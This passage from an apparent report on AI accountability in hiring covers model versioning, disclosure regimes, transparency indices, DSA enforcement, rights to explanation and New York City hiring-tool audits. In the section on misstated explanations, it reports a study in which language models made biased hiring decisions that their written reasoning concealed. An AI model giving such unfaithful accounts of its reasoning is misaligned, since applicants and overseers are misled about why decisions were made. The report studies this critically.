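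By contrast, New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Some audits published there omit the tool's version number, so a reader cannot tell whether they describe the tool now in use.

Facchini proposes that every response should identify the version that produced it, that providers should have to announce any change of model, and that each change should trigger a new audit. Employers should use a fixed version where they can, and keep the exact instructions they gave it. The study's own 2025 log did not store the name of the model that answered, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 was used is the program that sent the requests.

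An employer that records a model's version name would also have to repeat a small set of test applications regularly, because the model's results can change while its name stays the same. This happened with Claude, and OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output a few times a year. The employer could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, so that nobody else can change it.

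Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, because all 16 runs favoured elite founders. Such an audit could warn employers about a likely bias before they choose a model. But the advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, so a regulator with a numerical limit would still need results for the version in use.

Under Article 25 of the amended AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool and the company supplying its language model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. These rules give the provider some leverage to ask for version identifiers and advance notice in the agreement, although Facchini found no notice period in the Act itself.

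### The cost in storage and privacy

Storage costs little if the employer chooses sensibly what to keep. A million applications at 200 kilobytes each take up 200 gigabytes, and each version of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up another 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Saving the model's internal activity would take far more space. With 80 layers of 8,192 values each, at two bytes per value, a CV of 2,000 word fragments would produce about 2.6 gigabytes, so a million such CVs would produce about 2.6 million gigabytes. It is much cheaper to keep the input and the old version of the model, and recalculate the rest when someone needs it.

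Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete log contains the CVs of everyone the employer turned away, and a thief or a curious employee could read them. Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but someone investigating discrimination may want it years later.

*Mandato* reduces the conflict by putting only a hash of sensitive details in the log. The employer can store the CV separately and delete it later without breaking the chain. While the CV exists, anyone who has it can check whether it matches the log. The program should add a secret random number before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could identify a detail such as gender by trying every possible value. After the employer deletes the CV, nobody can rerun the decision or check whether the software misread the CV.

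Data on ethnicity or health are even harder to keep. Under the amended Act, an employer that uses them to look for bias must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the model later changes, the employer may have to ask a new group of applicants for the same information to repeat the audit.

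## Disclosure to the public, researchers and regulators

An employer's logs and a provider's training records normally stay inside the company. Applicants, journalists and regulators learn from them only if the company releases something, because it wants to or because a law requires it. Disclosures go to different recipients, who can do different things with them:

| Form | Main recipient | Example from hiring | What the recipient can do |
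|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | The person affected | "We use software to rank applications" | Complain, or apply elsewhere |
| Public register of government algorithms | Anyone | A city lists the tool that sorts applications for municipal jobs | Question the officials responsible |
| Model card or system card | Customers and experts | Error rates by group for the language model behind a tool | Compare products and repeat the tests |
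| Confidential filing | A regulator | The provider's full technical documentation | Order changes or impose a fine |
| Data access | Researchers | Figures on who saw a job advert on a large platform | Look for patterns that no single applicant could see |

A notice is the least informative form of disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates about an automated hiring tool at least ten business days before using it. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. From these notices, applicants can learn that a tool is used, but not how it treats people like them.

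A model card is a short document on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in a 2019 paper. Developers of large language models now often publish much longer system cards, which also cover safety tests and safeguards. Summaries of training data are another kind of public disclosure.

Confidential filings to regulators can include trade secrets and security details that no company would publish. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using those models internally. But nobody outside can tell whether the regulator read a filing or drew the right conclusion from it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly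 favour this kind of private disclosure, and argues that it cannot replace public disclosure.

### Five premises

Publishing a fact about a hiring tool does not make the tool any fairer. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied what they call targeted transparency, meaning laws that make organisations publish specific facts in order to change behaviour. They describe a cycle in which people use the facts to make different choices, and the organisation notices and responds. Applied to a hiring tool, the argument needs five premises:

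1. The information is released. The provider publishes the tool's selection rates for men and women.
2. It is true. The figures match what happens to real applicants.
3. Someone understands it. A customer or a journalist realises that an impact ratio of 0.70 is a warning.
4. That person can act. The customer can buy another tool, or a regulator can open a case.
5. The organisation responds in the right way. The provider corrects the tool, and does not simply stop publishing the figures.

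Fung, Graham and Weil found that disclosure works best when it fits into decisions that people already make. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade before they go in, need no expertise to read it and can easily eat elsewhere, and owners notice when customers stay away. (An early study concluded that the grades reduced food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and found no good evidence of this.) The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did much worse. People heard that the threat level was "orange", but not where the danger was or what to do about it.

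Job applicants are more like the people who heard the alerts, because someone who needs work cannot easily avoid every employer that uses ranking software. An employer choosing between hiring tools is more like the diner, so disclosure aimed at employers may work better than notices aimed at applicants. But employers will look for the information that matters to them, and they may care more about legal risk or cost than about fairness.

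### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known objection to this approach in *Seeing without Knowing*, first published in 2016. They argue that the ideal of transparency rests on the mistaken assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it, and that understanding it is enough to control it.

"Seeing without Knowing" (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of transparency. For example, a powerful organisation can ignore an embarrassing disclosure, or bury the important facts among thousands of trivial ones. Disclosure can expose vulnerable people. It can also shift the work of preventing harm onto individuals, who have to read the documents and protect themselves. And since systems change, a description may soon be out of date.

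Ananny and Crawford also think that the code is often the wrong place to look. They recommend examining how people, institutions and software interact across a system, as well as looking inside it. A hiring system, for example, includes the recruiter, and if the recruiter stops reading after the tenth name, inspecting the model's weights will not reveal that habit.

One reply is that this counts only against relying on disclosure alone. Looking across a system also requires information, such as the record of analysts' searches that Barcelona's auditor lacked.

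Another reply is that the public does not have to understand a disclosure if specialists do. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through a public records request, and few of the people who then argued about the program had looked at the data. This reply helps with the third premise but not the fourth, because a researcher who finds a disparity usually cannot order a change.

Regulators do have that authority, so the objection is much stronger against publication alone than against disclosure to a body that can impose fines. But disclosure to a regulator still depends on the first two premises, which are easier to test.

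### What AI companies publish

Foundation models are large AI models that other companies build products on, such as the language model inside a hiring tool. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator it satisfied. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

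The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven did, and for the other six the researchers gathered the information themselves, with some help from an AI agent. This was the third edition:

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap matters for bias tests as well, because a model may give the approved answer to a question from its training data and behave differently with a real applicant.

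The mean score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

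The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change of method. The researchers had begun asking companies for reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and Meta lost 29 points.

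On the resources behind their models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points on average as the rest. We would expect this from Fung, Graham and Weil's account, since business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract. But four companies is a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, had only a middling score overall.

A transparency score counts disclosures and weights them equally, so stating how much water a training run used counts as much as stating which risks the company tested for. The score measures how much a company disclosed but gives little evidence that its statements are true. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is fair, since a company could gain points by publishing an excellent evaluation showing that its model is biased. The scores are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment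 of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind them, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

### Registers of government algorithms

The Dutch government opened its public Algorithm Register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the register.

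The UK government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions affecting the public. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025. The UK and Dutch registers have both grown since then, but a register's length alone cannot show how complete it is. Checking that requires a separate list of the tools in use, which the Dutch auditors had.

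An outsider can roughly estimate the total number of tools with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a register has 100 entries, and a journalist searching contracts and budgets finds 50 tools, 10 of which are in the register. If the two lists are independent, about a fifth of all tools are in the register, so the total is about 100 / 0.2 = 500. If officials mostly register the large, well-known tools that a journalist would also find, the true total is higher.

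In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised New York City agencies' "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. His 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them. It relied on agencies to report their own tools.

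The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list could mean better reporting, more tools or both. The city council has also required a new office to analyse these tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June, and by late summer the city had budgeted six positions for it but announced little else.

A register entry can also be wrong. Amsterdam's entry for its welfare model was reassuring about equal treatment, but the pilot then revealed a bias against women.

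### Meta's advertisement archive

Information can also mislead even when every item is accurate. Meta's public archive, the Ad Library, lets anyone search the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about how Meta dealt with Japanese regulators, who were using the archive to check for scam adverts.

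According to the documents, staff identified the search terms people in Japan used most to find such adverts, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the adverts disappeared from its platforms as well as from the archive, and fewer scams in the archive meant fewer on the platforms.

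Meta has a point, since deleting a scam advert protects people whatever the motive. But the deletions could mislead a regulator that relies on its search results. Suppose there are 1,000 scam adverts and the regulator's usual searches find 200 of them. If the company deletes exactly those 200, the same searches will find none, although 800 remain on the platform. An auditor can be misled in the same way if the provider knows its queries in advance. The regulator would do better to change its search terms without warning or, if the archive allows it, to draw a random sample.

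Regulators with legal powers don't have to depend on an archive. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigators used external evidence, Meta's replies to formal requests and complaints from authorities in three countries. Meta can still contest the finding.

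### Platform data for researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), eligible researchers can get publicly accessible data to study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. The second route, which opened on 29 October 2025, covers internal data. It requires approval from a national regulator, as Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* explains.

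The European Commission lists LinkedIn as a very large platform, so researchers might use these rules to study who sees which job adverts there. The rules do not cover the software an employer uses to sort CVs, because it is not a platform.

Platforms mostly provide public data through special interfaces for researchers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested whether these interfaces contain what users see. They ran one simulated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and saved more than 4,000 recommended posts. They then looked for them through the interfaces.

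Much was missing. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, give the details:

- On Instagram, the minimum number of followers an account needed for inclusion excluded 49% of the posts.
- On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate for political posts was about twice as high.
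- TikTok's interface provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the platform sends to a user's browser with each post. For Instagram the figure was 100 of 236.
- Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, which the comments on a handful of popular posts could use up.

Posts that break a platform's rules are more likely to be missing from the data, so researchers can underestimate how common they were. If 100 of 1,000 political posts break the rules and the platform removes 80 of those before researchers look, the researchers will find 20 among the remaining 920, or about 2%, although 10% of the posts users could see broke the rules. The interfaces also leave out whether a platform has labelled or demoted a post, so researchers can't tell whether it reached few people because users found it dull or because the platform demoted it.

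The study used only one account on each platform, both following politics, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. Meta and TikTok have also revised what they count as public several times since then. Instagram's interface uses different post identifiers from the app, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match some posts by hand.

Platforms defend some restrictions on privacy grounds. TikTok has argued that looser safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The concern is reasonable for people with few followers, who may not expect a researcher to collect their posts. Bekavac and Palmieri answer that the platforms themselves were recommending these posts to strangers, and that limits on how researchers handle data would protect privacy better than leaving posts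 out. They also note that X sold comparable data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, X received the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission objected to X's paid blue checkmarks and to an advertisement archive that was not complete or reliable enough for outsiders to study. The third ground, researchers' access to data, accounted for €40 million of the fine. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means that platforms cannot use prices to restrict research and cannot ban researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages.

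X then submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists a better archive, free access for eligible researchers and faster decisions on their applications. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor will then assess it. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points.

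Bekavac and Palmieri think X's plan addresses who gets access but not what data they will get. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. It will stop forbidding scraping in its contracts, but could still block scraping by technical means. An auditor could confirm that the application form works and that X has removed the fee without learning anything about missing posts. Comparing the researchers' data with users' feeds, as Bekavac and Mayer did, would be a much better test.

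Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it, and that in September 2026 the US government applied to support X's challenge.

Cases against the other two platforms have moved more slowly. In December 2025, TikTok made binding promises about its advertisement archive, including to show each advert in full and update the archive faster. Both TikTok and Meta also face a complaint about researchers' access, which the European Commission made public in October 2025 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). On 6 November 2026, the Commission's enforcement log listed no fine for either company. At the end of that month, Meta settled the parts of the same case about how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The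 complaint about researchers' access appears to be still open.

The rules are spreading to AI companies. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as its deadline to comply. According to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function and include giving researchers access to data. The law does not define "publicly accessible" data even for social networks, and the term is harder to apply to a service that writes a separate answer for each user.

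## Explanations for the person affected by a decision

A rejected applicant can read every public register and system card and still not know why the hiring tool scored her at 0.47. She needs an explanation, meaning a statement of the factors that led a system to a particular output. Two EU laws give people a right to such an explanation, though neither covers every hiring decision.

### The right under data protection law

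Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of a particular decision, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

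The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as a bad risk. It later told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. In 2022 another court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

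The Court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand and use to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the good score it sent her and the rating that led to the refusal.

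The company had argued that it did not have to reveal more because of trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court ruled that national law cannot impose such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

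An expert appointed in Vienna wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the result. The Court did not adopt this list. CK can check and correct her own data, but the judgment seems to give her no general way to verify that the explanation is true.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. One of the GDPR's examples is online recruitment without human intervention, so an employer may argue that the right doesn't apply because a recruiter confirmed the rejection. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. A recruiter who spends three seconds on each rejection probably relies heavily on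 the tool, so the right may still apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person helps to make. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In hiring, this duty falls on the employer, which may know little about how its provider's tool works.

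It is less clear whether Article 86 already has any effect. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. According to a document in the Council of the EU's files on the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk while those rules do not apply. On that reading, applicants cannot use Article 86 until 2 December 2027, and even then tools already on the market may be exempt.

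### Factor scores and counterfactuals

A factor score states how much an input counted towards the result. A counterfactual states a change that would have led to a different result, such as "with two more years' experience you would have passed". Both are easy to calculate for a simple tool. Suppose the tool adds up

total = 0.88 + 0.1 × years of experience − 0.8 × years out of work + 0.3 if the applicant has a certificate

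The employer's records show that the applicant has six years of experience, two years out of work and no certificate. Her total is 0.88 + 0.6 − 1.6 = −0.12, which the tool converts into a score of 0.47. The threshold of 0.50 corresponds to a total of 0, so her total is 0.12 too low.

To calculate factor scores, the employer has to compare her with someone. Each factor's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the other person's. Shortlisted people might average eight years of experience and half a year out of work, with 40% holding the certificate. Shortlisted people who also spent two years out of work might average ten years of experience, with the same share holding the certificate.

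| Factor | Compared with everyone shortlisted | Compared with those shortlisted after two years out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Time out of work | −1.20 | 0 |
| Certificate | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Total difference | −1.52 | −0.52 |

The arithmetic is correct in both comparisons, but her career gap accounts for most of the difference in the first and none of it in the second, where her lack of experience is the main reason.

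Counterfactuals leave a similar choice. Any combination of changes that adds at least 0.12 to her total would have got her through:

| Change | New total | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years of experience | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| The certificate | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| One year less out of work | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| One more year of experience and one month less out of work | 0.05 | 0.51 |

These statements are all true, but they are not equally useful to her. She can take a course to get the certificate, but she cannot undo a career gap. The employer may also prefer to mention the certificate, because mentioning the gap could invite a discrimination complaint from a parent returning from leave.

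A counterfactual also does not guarantee a future outcome. If she gets the certificate but the employer has meanwhile raised the threshold to 0.55, her new score of 0.54 will be too low.

### What an applicant can do with an explanation

An explanation can expose a factual error. If the employer tells the applicant that two years out of work counted most against her, she may realise that the software misread the single year on her CV. But if the employer mentions only the certificate, which is equally true, she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

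She may also learn that the employer used a factor it should not have used, or one that has little to do with the job. Either gives her grounds to contest the decision, even if every entry in her record is correct.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. This is convincing for mistakes and redress, but many unfair practices are visible only across a large number of decisions. Suppose the tool rejects 10% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's because of a career gap. Every rejected applicant could receive the same accurate explanation, and none could tell from it that the tool rejects people from group B three times as often for this reason. Finding that out requires comparing the two groups' rejection rates.

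Even a summary of many decisions can hide discrimination. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated hiring among 2,000 job seekers. The chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other. They examined partial dependence plots, a common chart of how a model's average output changes with one input. If each year of age adds two points for men and subtracts two for women, and there are equal numbers of each, the plot for age is flat. An auditor has to plot each gender separately to see the problem.

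### Explanations added to an opaque model

Nobody can calculate factor scores this directly for a large language model or a combination of hundreds of decision trees, so engineers use a second program to explain a decision after the model has made it. This kind of explanation is called post-hoc.

LIME and SHAP are two popular programs for explaining a model's decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP starts from a set of reference applicants, replaces their values with hers one factor at a time, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders.

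Reasonable explanation methods can give different answers about the same decision without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, a model might deduct one point only from people who have both a career gap and no certificate. Removing either factor restores the whole point, so a method that removes one factor at a time attributes one point to each. SHAP, using someone with a certificate and no gap as the baseline, attributes half a point to each.

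Using standard datasets, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) showed in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest.

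The choice of model also changes the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could be quite different. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same model trained on random labels. In data on German borrowers, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

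Bordt and colleagues draw a distinction between cooperative and adversarial situations. Engineers who are debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, and can try several methods. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue wants an explanation that nobody can contest. Their argument against relying on post-hoc explanations in the second situation runs as follows:

1. A complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision.
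2. The organisation therefore has to choose a method, its settings and often a reference group, and many of these choices are defensible.
3. It can choose the combination whose explanation suits it best.
4. An outsider cannot show that this explanation is wrong, because there is no correct one to compare it with.
5. An examiner who can query the model to check the explanations would do better to ignore them and test the decisions directly.

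The first four steps seem right for complicated models, although the experiments show only that organisations have room to choose, not how often they abuse it. The fifth is persuasive for a regulator who wants to know whether a tool discriminates, but weaker for a single applicant, who cannot query the tool and wants to know about her own case. If the employer claims that a certificate would have got her through, a data protection authority could run her file again with the certificate added. This would reveal whether the claim was false, but not whether the employer had chosen a true one because it was harmless.

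The Court accepted that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation, but gave no rule for choosing one when many are available.

### Explanations that misstate what happened

Some explanations are wrong. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to collect the reasons TikTok gives users for recommending videos, and compared these with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were so generic that they appeared in every explanation.

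*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 34% figure more broadly, attributing it to "accounts" that had never commented, whereas the original abstract gives it as an example from "an account". The figure may also be out of date, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long. Still, the example shows that a large company can give users reasons that cannot be true. Solarova and colleagues add that auditors who rely on a platform's explanations may be checking the platform against its own inaccurate information.

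Users could easily spot TikTok's error because it concerned their own behaviour. An applicant who is told that her experience counted for 40% of her score has no similar way to check the figure.

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they can write fluent reasons for their own answers. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). The models could infer applicants' race or gender from clues such as college affiliations, and this biased their decisions, but their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. An employer who passed that reasoning on to applicants would give them a plausible explanation that left out a real cause of the decision.

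### Using an interpretable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already proposed a more radical solution in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and nobody can tell which people are affected.

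She also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. She finds that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or years of experience. Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting rearrest, based on age, sex and previous offences, which was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. She suggests that companies selling an opaque model for important decisions should at least have to report how well an interpretable one performs.

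This argument is strong when a hiring tool uses a few dozen facts about each applicant. It is weaker when the tool reads whole CVs or interview answers, because a language model may pick up relevant details that no short formula contains. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism won't apply to interpretable models, but they warn that requiring such models could hold back innovation. They also knew of no research on how these models perform when the parties' interests conflict.

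People do not always use a readable model well. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, participants who could see a simple model's weights were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

A readable model can also be unfair. Anyone can see that the hiring formula deducts 0.8 for each year out of work, but it still turns away parents returning from leave. The formula also allowed two contradictory-looking sets of factor scores and at least four true counterfactuals, even though it is fully interpretable. The employer could let applicants enter their own details and try out changes, so that it no longer chooses the reason for them. But some applicants would also learn exactly which details to exaggerate.

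## What legally required audits have delivered so far

New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms at about the same time, and US crime laboratories have had a national standard for auditing DNA software since 2020. Researchers have examined audit reports from all three.

### What Local Law 144 requires

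New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids an employer to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it started using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

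The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures on age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. To count as independent, the auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

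New York City's audit law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists three grounds for a complaint (no audit, no posted summary and no notice), and a low ratio is not one of them. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio could help someone bring a case under them.

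The city's rules include an example audit of 2,571 applicants. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 52.2% of White men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.789. This low figure appears without comment. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also have omitted the group because it makes up only 0.7% of the applicants.

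The model audit also contains a mistake. The table of racial and ethnic groups shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97. The table that splits Hispanic applicants by sex shows 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. The second table has 13 fewer applicants, too few to explain its 32 fewer selections. Readers can notice the mistake only because the audit gives the number of applicants as well as the ratios.

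The law's rules cover employers only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's rating therefore needs no audit, but it would need one if it gave the score 51% of the weight. Outsiders can rarely check how an employer uses the tool.

### Few employers publish an audit

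*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the first months of enforcement. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have used one in a way the rules don't cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, emailed their notices to applicants, or posted the audit where the students could not find it. Some had probably never heard of the law, or had decided that publishing was too risky. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one.

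The students' findings don't show how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, so the share of those covered employers that complied with the duty to post audits is unknown. If only the 18 that posted audits used covered tools, the compliance rate was 100%. If half of the 391 did, it was about 9%, and if all of them did, it was about 5%.

An employer also has reasons not to look for bias. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law does not say whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might provide evidence for one.

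Selective publication may help to explain why the published figures looked so good, though nobody knows how much of it took place. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 30 find a ratio below 0.8. If the other 70 all publish but only 6 of these 30 do, 8% of the published audits will show a low ratio, compared with 30% of all the audits.

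Some employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is hard to tell whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require audits of the recruiters who read CVs instead.

### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central list of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

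At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This does not mean that more than half of the tools were biased, though some of the disparities may well be real. An audit can easily compare 14 combinations of sex and race. If a tool is fair and each group independently has a 5% chance of falling below 0.8 by chance, about half of all such audits will contain a low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had less than four fifths of a White group's rate, while the others showed no clear pattern.

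The apparently good results are no more reliable. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants of unknown group than of known group. By Gerchick and colleagues' worst-case bounds, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8 in audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. If the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the known ones, this would fall to 28%. (These are shares of all the ratios, whereas the 53% is a share of audits.)

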